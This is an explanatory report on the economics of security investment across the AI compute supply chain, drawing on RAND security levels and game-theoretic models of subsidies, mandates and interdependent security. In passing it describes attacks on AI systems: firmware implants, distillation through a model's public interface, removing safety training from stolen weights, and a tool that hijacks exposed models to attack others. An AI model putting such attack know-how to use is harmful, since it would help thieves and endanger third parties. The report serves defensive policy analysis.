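# Government support for security investment across the AI compute supply chain

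## The AI compute supply chain and why its security is a public question

The AI compute supply chain consists of the firms that make AI chips, the firms that run those chips in data centres, and the firms that use them to train AI models and sell access to those models. An advanced model needs all three. Each firm decides for itself how much to spend on security, yet a break-in at one can expose another's property or give a dangerous tool to people who would use it to attack the public. It is therefore a public question whether governments should pay for stronger protection, require it, or leave it to the firms.

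The term "AI supply chain" often covers more than this. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also includes raw materials, training data and code. Brackett warns that a definition can be too wide to guide priorities or too narrow to catch the risks. She also argues that policymakers and companies will have to establish trust in the whole chain, not just in single components, which is a reason to look at the three kinds of firm together.

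### Three layers and what each protects

Chip makers design accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running a model. A handful of companies manufacture them, and Brackett singles out Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Chip makers have to protect their designs and their firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip or server before the operating system loads.

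Cloud providers own or operate the data centres. They protect hosts, meaning the servers that run customers' work, and the networks that connect those servers to each other and to the outside world.

Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, protect model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, notes that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes. Defenders can therefore at least watch for large transfers. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques that make models better or cheaper, and some can be passed on in a few lines of code or a casual conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, points out that stolen weights give a thief a working model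 at once. A stolen technique is useful only to an actor with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that actor can reuse it in later models.

One company can operate at several of these layers. Google designs its own accelerators, runs data centres and trains models, and Amazon designs chips for its own cloud. Such a company bears more of the damage from its own security weaknesses than a chip maker that sells to other companies, so it has more reason to fix them. A developer that rents its machines relies on its contract and whatever inspection the provider allows.

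### One model, from the chip factory to the user

The supply chain begins with accelerators. A spy in the design firm or the factory could copy the design, which mostly hurts the chip maker, or tamper with the product, which hurts everyone who uses it later. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, places attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and malicious code in it can survive a reinstallation or even a new disk, so a cloud provider may wipe a server without removing the infection. One failure at the chip maker can therefore expose every provider that bought the affected parts and every developer that rents machines from those providers.

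Once the provider installs the chips and rents them out, the developer is exposed to the provider's staff, network and other customers. Providers often split accelerators among several tenants, and Guo and Tomlinson describe how an operator that does not properly clear a chip's memory between jobs can leave remnants of one tenant's data for the next to read. A customer who rents a whole physical server may also get deep enough access to plant code in its start-up firmware, which could endanger the provider and later renters. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and data centre operators, each of whom needs protection that partly depends on the other two.

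Training takes weeks or months, during which the weights sit in the memory of accelerators that the developer may neither own nor have designed. The developer also adds its own weak points. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on the highest level of protection, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops. Developers also build on a great deal of outside code. In December 2022, for example, attackers used a malicious add-on package to target PyTorch, an open-source framework for building models.

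The developer then puts the model into service by copying its weights onto many servers, in some cases on a customer's own premises, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy. Attackers can also imitate the model through its public interface. In a distillation attack, they send it a very large number of questions and train a cheaper model on the answers, without needing access to the weights. Three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six China-based AI firms of doing this to leading US models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A security failure at this stage can also expose users' prompts and documents, which pass through machines the users cannot inspect.

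### Five security levels

How much protection is enough depends on who is attacking. RAND's 2024 report gave the industry a common scale, from security level 1 (SL1) to security level 5 (SL5), and defined each level by the attacker a system should be able to stop. The research team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. It then asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, and listed measures that would probably hold off each class. The table shows the size of each attacker, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce from the report. The budgets cover a single operation and exclude any infrastructure the attacker already has.

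| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but much more access | Up to $1 million |
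| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The attacker at SL4 has only ten times the money of the attacker at SL3, but it also has state backing, which includes legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The strongest states can mount more than 100 such operations a year.

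A developer cannot reach the levels on this scale alone. Even SL1 relies on the physical security of cloud providers' data centres. At SL3, RAND expects suppliers, including those of air conditioners, to be about as secure as the developer. At SL4, critical protections have to be in the hardware, which may change how providers set up their data centres. At SL5, hardware should come only from the organisation itself or from an extremely reliable source. Extra spending on one kind of threat also does not make up for a gap elsewhere, since excellent software defences do not stop a technician who takes a bribe.

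The scale is based on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top two levels ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop anybody to the belief that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND also said that its lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a government that wanted to attach a payment or a penalty to SL4 would first have to turn the list into requirements that an inspector could check.

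There is little public evidence of which security level firms have reached. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much lower, but she said no public source gave the answer. According to HuffPost Greece's *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, a later Financial Times report cited two people who knew the results of security assessments and placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below it. If this second-hand, anonymous account is right, those two companies could probably hold off a criminal gang but not the routine work of a leading intelligence service. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that builders can now do so with proven technology, but only at sites that run finished models with fixed software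 and little connection to the outside.

### The cost that falls on outsiders

The argument for public involvement starts from externalities, which are the costs and benefits of a firm's choices that fall on others. Companies already have a commercial reason to guard their models, so a gap between their defences and the strongest attackers' capabilities does not by itself justify government involvement.

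Suppose that thieves copy a developer's model weights and sell them to a criminal group, which uses the model to break into the computers of a hospital that never dealt with the developer. When the model runs on machines the developer controls, the developer can refuse such requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. Thiergart stresses that the thief can also remove the safety training. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos likewise calls the safeguards on models that people run on their own machines "effectively meaningless". Using a stolen model is also cheap. RAND's 2024 report cited an estimate of less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4.

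The developer also loses sales and some of its lead over rivals when its model is stolen, so it will buy a fair amount of protection without prompting. But it will underinvest in measures that are worth their price only when harm to outsiders, such as the hospital, is counted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and outsiders $3 billion, and that a safeguard lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point a year. The safeguard is then worth $10 million a year to the developer and $40 million a year to everyone together. If it costs $20 million a year, the developer will reasonably decline it, although society would be better off with it. The developer is itself an outsider if the thieves get in through the cloud provider, because the provider decides how much to spend on that protection and may lose a customer but not the model.

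A small version of this already happens. Symantec, a security company, captured the instructions of an attack tool that hunts for AI models whose owners have left them open to the internet and orders them to break into other people's systems, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes. The careless owner pays for the computing, and the targets bear the rest. (Symantec caught the instructions with a decoy that did not carry them out, so the case shows what the tool's operators intended and not how much damage they did.)

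The size of the outside harm from the theft of a leading model is much less clear, because it depends on what the thieves could have obtained lawfully. Some developers publish their weights, which makes guarding any particular copy pointless. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, says that its published model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them in certain categories. The closer published models come to closed ones, the less a thief gains by stealing a closed one. Thiergart answers that sabotage of a model or its training data would remain a danger even if China had caught up, and that other capable states would still have reasons to attack.

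Leaks can also benefit outsiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it contested whether the spread of broad improvements in AI technique helps or harms society on balance, but they warn that certain techniques could help non-experts develop dangerous capabilities. The argument from externalities is therefore strongest for the weights of models that could do serious harm and that no model with published weights can match, and weaker for secrets whose value is mainly commercial.

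### The levers

A government that believes firms spend too little has several ways to change that.

A subsidy is public money or a tax reduction that lowers a firm's cost of protection. Thiergart suggests making access to cheaper power conditional on a certain security level, which would be a subsidy if the state covered the difference in price.

A mandate is a legal duty to reach a stated level of security, regardless of who pays for it. For example, a law could forbid a developer to train its most capable models at a site below SL4. Mandates are familiar outside AI, and RAND has studied the regimes that enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors. A state can also combine a mandate with a subsidy by ordering an improvement and reimbursing part of the bill.

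A procurement condition is a security requirement that binds only firms that want to sell to the government. In the United States, for example, cloud services for federal agencies must meet the requirements of a programme called FedRAMP, but providers that serve only private customers can ignore it.

Public provision means the government supplies a security good itself, such as research, testing, intelligence or secure facilities. The agencies' warning about distillation is a modest example, since any developer can act on it without gathering the intelligence themselves.

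Liability requires a firm to pay for harm after it happens. The hospital in the example would sue the developer, or the cloud provider through which the thieves got in.

Each lever has drawbacks. A subsidy may pay for protection that the firm would have bought anyway; the share of subsidised spending that would not otherwise have happened is called its additionality. Stricter security also slows the work it protects, and RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Governments therefore face the questions of whether chip makers, cloud providers and model developers spend too little on security, counting harm to each other and to the public, and, if so, which lever would raise that spending with acceptable drawbacks.

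## Models of protection that depends on other firms

Security spending protects a firm less when attackers can still reach it through other firms. Economists call this interdependent security, and *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) set out the standard model. Its main example was airlines. An airline could screen its own passengers' bags, but at the time only El Al also screened bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 entered the baggage system in Malta and was transferred to the aircraft. An AI developer has much the same problem if it guards its own offices well but rents servers with infected firmware.

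### Two firms

Two identical firms decide simultaneously, and only once, whether to buy protection at a cost of c a year. An unprotected firm has probability p of losing L to an attack on its own systems. Protection eliminates that risk but does not stop attacks that arrive through the other firm. An unprotected firm also has probability q of causing the other firm to lose L. A firm that is breached twice still loses only L.

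Suppose that L is $1,000 million, p is 0.2 and q is 0.1. These illustrative numbers come from Kunreuther and Heal, with a currency added, and are not estimates for AI firms. The table shows one firm's expected cost in each case.

| | Neighbour is protected | Neighbour is unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Firm buys protection | c | c + qL = c + $100m |
| Firm does not | pL = $200m | pL + (1 − p)qL = $280m |

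The last cell includes the factor (1 − p) because the neighbour's breach adds damage only if the firm has not already suffered its own. There is an 80% chance that it has not, so the neighbour's breach adds $80 million rather than $100 million.

If the neighbour is protected, the firm invests when c is below pL, or $200 million. If the neighbour is unprotected, it invests when c + qL is below pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to c < p(1 − q)L, or $180 million. The second threshold is $20 million lower because both attacks would have succeeded in 2% of cases (0.2 × 0.1), and in those cases the firm loses $1,000 million whether or not it paid for protection.

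If protection costs less than $180 million, each firm invests whatever it expects the other to do. At $190 million, its decision depends on what it expects. If its neighbour is protected, a firm invests, because it pays $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. If its neighbour is unprotected, it doesn't, because it would face $290 million with protection and $280 million without. This gives two Nash equilibria, or outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing only its own decision. Either both invest and bear $190 million each, or neither does and they bear $280 million each. If one firm made a believable promise to invest, the other would want to invest too, and both would reach the cheaper outcome.

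If protection costs $260 million, a promise to invest does not help, because each firm would rather bear the $200 million risk than pay, even if its neighbour is protected. Neither invests, and each has an expected loss of $280 million. Both would be better off if both paid the $260 million. With these numbers, any cost between $200 million and $280 million produces this prisoner's dilemma.

The upper limit of $280 million counts only the firms' own losses. Suppose each breach also costs outsiders $500 million, including losses to the hospital in the earlier example. An unprotected firm with an unprotected neighbour suffers a breach 28% of the time, which adds $140 million of expected harm. Protecting both firms would then be worthwhile at any cost up to $420 million each, but the thresholds at which they buy protection would stay at $180 million and $200 million.

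### More firms, and tipping

With more than two firms, the result depends on how the damage spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so the other airlines share the danger from an unprotected one. Kunreuther and Heal calculate that with ten airlines and the same p, q and L, the lower threshold is about $181 million, almost the same as with two. In a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others, so each additional unprotected neighbour multiplies the threshold by (1 − q). A firm with nine unprotected neighbours invests only if protection costs less than about $77 million. The threshold approaches zero as the network grows.

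The AI compute supply chain resembles the computer network more than the airlines, because a firmware flaw that harms one buyer of a chip remains just as dangerous to other buyers.

The same formula shows tipping, in which investment by some firms makes investment worthwhile for the rest. Suppose there are ten connected firms and protection costs $150 million. A firm invests if it has two unprotected neighbours, because its threshold is then $162 million, but not if it has three, which lowers the threshold to $146 million. If seven firms are protected, each of the other three has only two unprotected neighbours, so all three invest. If only six are protected, the other four do not invest, and the six would save money by dropping their own protection.

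*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives the conditions for tipping, in which investment by some firms leads the rest to invest, when firms differ in size and exposure. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group that can tip the rest is also the cheapest to persuade. A government could therefore start a cascade with the fewest firms and at the lowest cost, but it would need to know which firms belong to that group.

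### A chain in which risk flows downstream

The two airlines endanger each other equally, but risk in the AI compute supply chain is uneven. A flaw in a chip affects the cloud provider and the developer, while a break-in at the developer rarely affects the chip maker. *Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) describes a version of the model in which one firm can endanger another without being endangered in return. Each firm's threshold then depends only on the firms that can put it at risk.

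If all three firms have the same p, q and L, the chip maker's threshold is always $200 million because no upstream firm can infect it. The cloud provider's threshold is $200 million if the chip maker is protected and $180 million if it is not. The developer's threshold is $200 million if both suppliers are protected, $180 million if only one is, and $162 million if neither is.

If protection costs each firm $190 million, the chip maker invests whatever the other firms do. That makes investment worthwhile for the provider, and then for the developer. The bad outcome of the two-firm game does not occur, because no firm has to guess what a firm downstream will do.

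If protection instead costs the chip maker $210 million and the others still $190 million each, the chip maker declines. This lowers the provider's threshold to $180 million, so the provider declines too, and so does the developer. The three firms' expected losses are $200 million, $280 million and $352 million, or $832 million in total, while protecting all three would have cost $590 million. A shortfall of $10 million at the top of the chain therefore costs the firms $242 million, which a company that owned all three layers would avoid by paying the $210 million.

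Securing the developer, by contrast, would barely change the provider's threshold. Even if an unprotected developer could infect its provider 1% of the time, through the firmware of a rented server, the threshold would rise only from $198 million to $200 million.

Giving the chip maker the same L as the other firms is also generous. If a flaw in its product would cost it $500 million in recalls and lost sales, its threshold is $100 million, however much its customers would lose. The chip maker may therefore have the least reason to buy protection, even though its protection matters most to the chain.

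One objection is that firms in a supply chain, unlike strangers on a network, have contracts with each other, so a cloud provider that gains from safer chips can pay more for them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a related case in which one company sells access to a language model to several competing firms, and only those firms bear the cost when the model misbehaves. The model company still has a reason to invest in safety, because it can charge more for access to a safer model. But it invests before it negotiates the fees, which may return only part of what the investment is worth to its customers, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or the market as a whole. By contrast, competition generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits.

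Tsoy's model is about toxic answers and bad advice. It leaves out theft and catastrophic risks, so it offers an analogy for security rather than direct evidence. The analogy is fairly close, though, because Tsoy points out that the formula for the cost of accidents is mathematically identical to one economists use for the risk of security breaches. The model suggests that contracts can narrow the gap at the top of the chain without necessarily closing it.

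### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

In the models so far, each firm protects its own systems. When several firms protect the same thing, the result depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes three cases and illustrates them with the walls of a city. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into one wall, on the height of that wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

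Suppose two AI developers rely on the same open-source code, and its safety depends on the total number of people who check it. If each were the only user, Firm A would pay for ten reviewers and Firm B for six. When both use the code, A hires ten and B free rides by hiring none, because ten is already more than B would pay for. The two firms together would gain from more than ten reviewers, but A stops hiring when another reviewer is no longer worth the cost to A alone.

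Now suppose that firms A and B each guard a copy of the same secret, and that the secret is only as safe as the site with fewer guards. A would like ten guards at each site and B would like six. A gains nothing from a seventh guard if B stops at six, so the best stable outcome is six each. Worse outcomes can also be stable, because if each firm expects the other to hire two guards, both hire two. The best number per site for the two firms together is between six and ten.

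| Case | What sets the security of the whole | Which firm determines the level | Part of the AI chain that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum of all efforts | The firm with the most to gain per dollar; the rest free ride | Checking shared open-source code, such as PyTorch |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | The firm with the least to gain per dollar | Several sites that hold copies of the same weights |
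| Best effort | The largest single effort | The firm with the most to gain per dollar; the rest free ride | Finding and publishing a fix for a flaw in a widely used chip |

Varian was writing about programmers and system administrators, so the matches in the last column are approximate. Most real systems also mix the cases. For example, after someone publishes a fix for a flawed chip (best effort), every data centre still has to install it (weakest link).

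People often cite the weakest link as a reason for government action, but the model gives only qualified support. If all the firms have the same costs and the same stakes, the best stable outcome is exactly the one that would be best for them as a group. They can still get stuck at a lower level, and a difference in stakes drags everybody down to the least interested firm. Total effort is worse in this respect, because the firms always do too little. (Both results count only the firms' own benefits. Harm to outsiders would make the level too low in either case.)

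Varian also finds that adding firms with different costs makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include a firm that can do the work cheaply. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include a firm that finds protection expensive. A developer that places its weights with more hosts therefore raises the risk that one of them will protect the weights poorly.

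Reliability also depends on whether one firm acts first. If the second firm can see what the first did, reliability in the weakest-link case settles at its best stable level, because the first firm knows the second will match its effort. In the total-effort case, acting first can let the firm that is more willing to invest hold back and leave the effort to the other, so reliability stays the same or falls.

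### When others' protection invites free riding

A neighbour's protection makes a firm more willing to invest in Kunreuther and Heal's model, but less willing in Varian's example of code reviewers. The difference depends largely on whether a firm's own measures can stop problems that reach it through other firms.

If protection in the two-firm example also blocked attacks that arrive through the neighbour, a firm would save $280 million by investing when its neighbour is unprotected, but only $200 million when its neighbour is protected. If protection cost $260 million, exactly one firm would buy it. The other would free ride, and its expected loss would fall from $280 million to $200 million.

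Free riding is not always wasteful. Here the pair's total cost is $460 million, compared with $520 million if both firms invested. But if protection costs $300 million, neither firm buys it, even though protecting one would save the pair $60 million.

Kunreuther and Heal give the example of vaccination, which benefits you less when more of the people around you are immune. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) gives the example of anti-malware software, which also protects the people in a user's address book, so they gain less from installing it themselves.

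*A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) models two kinds of protection in a large random network, where attacks strike some members directly and then spread from neighbour to neighbour. If protection stops all attacks, each new buyer reduces the others' incentive to buy, and the network settles at a single level with too few buyers. If protection stops only direct attacks, each new buyer increases the others' incentive, and there can be two stable outcomes, one in which everybody buys and one in which nobody does.

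Between these extremes they found that a better security product can have fewer users. In their example, each member has ten neighbours on average, an unprotected member has a 1% chance of a direct infection, and an infected neighbour passes the infection on half the time. If a product stops every direct infection, cuts the chance of catching one from an infected neighbour to 10%, and costs 30% of the potential loss, solving their equations gives adoption of about 98%. If an improved version at the same price cuts that chance to zero, adoption falls to about 77%. Adoption falls because the weaker product protects people properly only if nearly everyone uses it, while the perfect one makes the network safe enough for almost a quarter of the members to go without.

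Security can improve even when adoption falls. In the same calculation, the share of members who suffer an infection falls from about 10% to about 7%, and the average cost per member also falls. A government that judged its policy by the number of firms using a product could therefore conclude that the policy had failed when it had improved security.

The AI supply chain has both protection that leaves a firm exposed to its suppliers' security failures and protection that covers them. Background checks on a developer's staff are the first kind, which fits Kunreuther and Heal's model. They don't protect against a flaw in the developer's chips, so they are worth more when its suppliers are secure. A method that kept model weights unreadable even on a compromised server would be the second kind, more like a vaccine. It would make the developer safer, but also less willing to pay extra for a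 well-guarded provider.

### Attackers who choose their targets

In all of these results, an attack strikes with a fixed probability whatever the firms do, but a spy or a thief looks for an easy way in. Kunreuther and Heal discuss this difference using burglar alarms. A visible alarm sends the burglar to another house, so it harms the neighbours and gives them a reason to buy alarms as well. A hidden device has the opposite effect, because criminals cannot tell who has one and every house becomes riskier to rob. They cite a study of LoJack, a concealed tracker for stolen cars, in which the buyers received less than 10% of the total benefit to society.

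Whether a developer's security investment helps or harms other developers therefore depends partly on what attackers can see. A developer that advertises its strong defences may push criminals toward other developers, but one that gets better at detecting and tracing intruders without saying where may protect its rivals too.

Chan and colleagues add a deliberate attacker to the Kunreuther and Heal model. The attacker can strike at most one firm, bears a cost if it strikes, and wants to do as much total damage as possible. No fixed set of choices is stable. If every firm is protected, the attacker stays away, so each firm would save money by dropping its protection, and then the attacker would return. In the stable outcome, firms invest and the attacker strikes with particular probabilities.

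In an example with new invented numbers, a chip maker supplies a cloud provider, which supplies a developer. A strike on an unprotected firm causes a loss of $1,000 million there with probability 0.4, and at each firm downstream with probability 0.2. Protection costs each firm $100 million, and a strike costs the attacker $100 million. The expected damage from a strike is $800 million at an unprotected chip maker, $600 million at the provider and $400 million at the developer. The attacker has no preferred target when the chip maker is protected with probability 87.5%, the provider with 83% and the developer with 75%. The attacker strikes each firm a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing.

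So the firm that could do the most harm to others invests most often, although it cares only about its own losses, because it would otherwise be the most attractive target. Chan and colleagues call this reassuring, and it reduces the earlier worry about the top of the chain. But the result depends on the attacker wanting to harm everyone. A thief who wants one developer's weights gains nothing from the damage that a flawed chip does to other customers.

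The attacker strikes only once, which also removes the original reason for tipping. The $20 million gap between the thresholds came from cases in which a firm suffered both its own attack and its neighbour's in the same period, which can no longer happen. If protection does not block attacks that come through other firms, a firm's decision then depends only on how likely it is to be attacked directly. Its neighbours can still influence that decision by driving the attacker toward it.

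Chan and colleagues also ran simulations on a map of the internet with 27,106 connected networks, this time with protection that blocked nearly all attacks through neighbours. In the version with fixed costs and losses, the most likely direct targets were networks at the edge with few outgoing links, rather than hubs. No network invested in protection. So the presence of deliberate attackers does not guarantee that firms will protect themselves.

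The attacker in this model decides at the same time as the firms. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) instead studies attackers that observe the defences before they choose. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same order of moves, on the grounds that firms choose the architecture of their systems in advance and attackers can then study it. This order seems realistic for data centres, which take years to build and are hard to hide.

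When attackers look for weak targets, firms can spend too much on security as well as too little. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) modelled firms that hold each other's confidential information. When attacks were random, the firms always invested too little. When attackers chose their targets, firms in some networks invested too much because each tried to look less vulnerable than the others. As sharing became more likely, and a leak therefore more damaging, these firms went from investing too much to investing too little.

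Researchers disagree about when interdependent firms invest too much or too little in protection. *Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Acemoglu et al., 2015) finds that both are possible even when attacks are random, so the general claim that such firms always underinvest is too strong.

There is still reason to expect underinvestment within a single AI supply chain, because firms overspend only when they can push the attacker onto somebody else. If a thief wants a particular set of weights, a developer that hardens its offices may only send the thief to its cloud provider and lose the weights anyway. La makes a similar point about poorly defended networks, which skilled hackers use as stepping stones to better-protected ones. Pushing attackers onto somebody else is more plausible between rival developers, or when the attackers are criminals who would accept any model.

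A determined attacker may be impossible to deter. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up if the defender's costs, relative to its stakes, are lower than the attacker's. If they are higher, the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything it can. A developer may well face this second case when a state badly wants its model.

### How much depends on numbers that nobody has

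Nobody has measured p, q or L for the AI compute supply chain. Chan and colleagues describe such attacks as rare and notoriously hard to estimate statistically, and AI firms have published few of the details needed for an estimate. The models can therefore show how a failure might happen, but not whether chip makers, cloud providers or developers are spending too little, or by how much. La says his model's quantitative findings may not hold in practice.

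The missing numbers also affect which remedy looks sensible. In the two-firm game, a promise or a push to one firm would be enough across a range of costs pqL wide, or $20 million. Across another range, (1 − p)qL wide, or $80 million, neither firm invests whatever the other does, although both would gain from joint protection. The second range is four times as wide as the first when p is 0.2, and would be 49 times as wide if p were 0.02. A government could therefore expect less from getting a few firms to go first when successful attacks are rarer, at least if each firm has only one neighbour. In a large, densely connected network, tipping works across a much wider range of costs.

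If q is close to zero, both ranges nearly vanish, and the case for public action depends only on harm to outsiders, which is probably the hardest loss to estimate.

Security also comes in degrees, as RAND's five levels show, whereas the models treat it as a single purchase that a firm either makes or declines. Even expensive measures leave some risk of a direct attack. Firms in a real supply chain deal with each other for years, so they can inspect, complain and change suppliers, which players cannot do in a game played only once. The models also assume that managers know the odds and expect their neighbours to calculate as carefully as they do. Researchers have tested how people behave in such games in the laboratory.

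## Models of subsidies, mandates and liability

### Subsidies and mandates in the two-firm game

In the two-firm game, the best policy depends mainly on the price of protection. Each firm will pay up to $200 million a year for protection if its neighbour is protected and up to $180 million if not. If neither is protected, each expects to lose $280 million. The table shows what it would take to protect both firms at three prices, excluding harm to outsiders.

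| Price of protection per firm | Smallest total subsidy that makes both invest | Effect of a mandate on each firm, compared with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| $190m | Just over $10m | Saves $90m |
| $260m | Just over $140m | Saves $20m |
| $400m | Just over $420m | Costs $120m |

If protection costs $190 million, both firms can remain unprotected even though both would prefer to have protection. A subsidy of just over $10 million brings one firm's cost below $180 million, so it invests whatever it expects the other to do. Once that firm is protected, the other invests without a subsidy. The government may not have to spend the money, because it could promise to pay the first firm only if that firm invests and its neighbour does not. The promise is enough to make the first firm invest, and its neighbour then invests too, so the government owes nothing.

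When protection costs $260 million per firm, subsidising one firm no longer leads the other to invest. The government would have to pay the first firm just over $80 million, and the second would still prefer an expected loss of $200 million to spending $260 million. The second firm would also get the whole benefit, because its expected loss would fall by $80 million while the subsidised firm only broke even. Protecting both would take a further subsidy of just over $60 million. A mandate would protect both without public money, and each firm would be better off because it would pay $260 million to avoid an expected loss of $280 million. Firms in this position have a reason to ask for regulation, because each is willing to pay only if the other has to.

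At $400 million, joint protection costs the firms $240 million more than it saves them, so it is worthwhile only if breaches also harm the public. Two unprotected firms suffer an average of 0.56 breaches a year between them, so the public harm has to exceed about $430 million per breach ($240 million divided by 0.56). If it does, a mandate makes society better off and the firms worse off. The government could cover the firms' losses by reimbursing each of them $120 million, for a total of $240 million, compared with the $420 million it would need to persuade them with subsidies alone. The mandate requires less public money because each firm can count on the other's protection, and that benefit offsets part of what it spends on its own.

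The effect of a subsidy in a supply chain also depends on which firm receives it. In the earlier example, where the chip maker declined to invest and the cloud provider and developer followed, a subsidy of just over $10 million to the chip maker would lead all three to invest. The developer would need just over $28 million, and its investment would not lead the other two to invest. Its protection would also not be worth the money, because it would cost $190 million and reduce the developer's expected loss by only $162 million while its suppliers remained exposed.

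### How much a single firm should spend

Firms usually decide how much protection to buy, and not just whether to buy it. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, published the standard model of that decision in 2002, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates it. Let D be the loss that a firm expects in a year if it spends nothing extra on security. D is the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage. Spending an amount z leaves a share s(z) of the risk, and each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. The firm chooses z to maximise

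D − D·s(z) − z,

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. It stops when another dollar of security would avoid less than a dollar of expected loss. For the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb considered, the best z is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of D.

Suppose a developer expects to lose $200 million a year, and spending z million dollars divides the risk by 1 + z/50. The first $50 million halves the risk, and the next $50 million lowers it only from a half to a third of its original level. The developer does best by spending $50 million, a quarter of its expected loss.

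*Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, extended the model to costs that fall on others. From society's point of view, D must include outsiders' losses. If their expected loss is $600 million a year, D is $800 million and the best spending is $150 million, three times what the developer would choose for itself. A subsidy or mandate would have to bring about the other $100 million. The 37% limit now applies to the combined loss, so no rule should make this developer spend more than about $294 million. The executives interviewed for the study gave little or no thought to costs outside their firms, as the model assumes.

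The 37% limit does not hold for every kind of protection. In the two-firm game, a firm can buy only full protection or none, so a firm with a protected neighbour pays $190 million, or 95% of the $200 million loss it avoids. Defence against a state agency may be closer to this case, since half of the measures needed for SL4 could leave the agency an easy way in. A government that applied the 37% limit to such defence could set its requirements too low.

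The original model also has no attacker who responds to the defences. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended it to attacks that stronger defences divert to another target. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. In this model, the defender's best spending can jump between nothing and a full defence as the system's initial vulnerability changes, and it can be almost as large as the entire loss from a breach. The Gordon-Loeb level of spending is too low for a wide range of vulnerabilities.

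### Voluntary schemes that pay for themselves

AI firms could also try to solve the problem without the government, through an industry scheme in which firms that benefit from others' protection pay the firms that provide it. Ideally, members would invest the amounts that minimise the group's total costs, and every firm would prefer joining to staying out while the others joined. The money paid in would also cover the money paid out.

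Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, proved that no payment scheme can guarantee all three in every case, because a firm outside the scheme still benefits from the security that members buy and so has little reason to pay for membership.

They give a counterexample that resembles a chip maker with many customers. One firm's spending protects every firm, so the cheapest arrangement is for that firm to do all the spending. Suppose the chip maker has nine customers, and each of the ten firms expects to lose $1 billion a year without protection. Every $100 million the chip maker spends divides each firm's expected loss by about 2.7.

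If the chip maker decides alone, it spends about $230 million, and each firm's expected loss falls to $100 million. The group does best if the chip maker spends about $460 million, which lowers each firm's expected loss to $10 million and saves the nine customers a total of $810 million. The chip maker itself would save only $90 million by spending the extra $230 million, so it would want about $140 million in compensation.

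Together, the customers gain several times that amount, but none of them has a reason to pay its share. If one customer left, the remaining members would still want the chip maker to spend about $450 million. The departing customer's expected loss would rise from $10 million to $11.1 million, so it would pay at most $1.1 million to stay. The nine customers would contribute about $10 million in total, leaving the scheme $130 million short.

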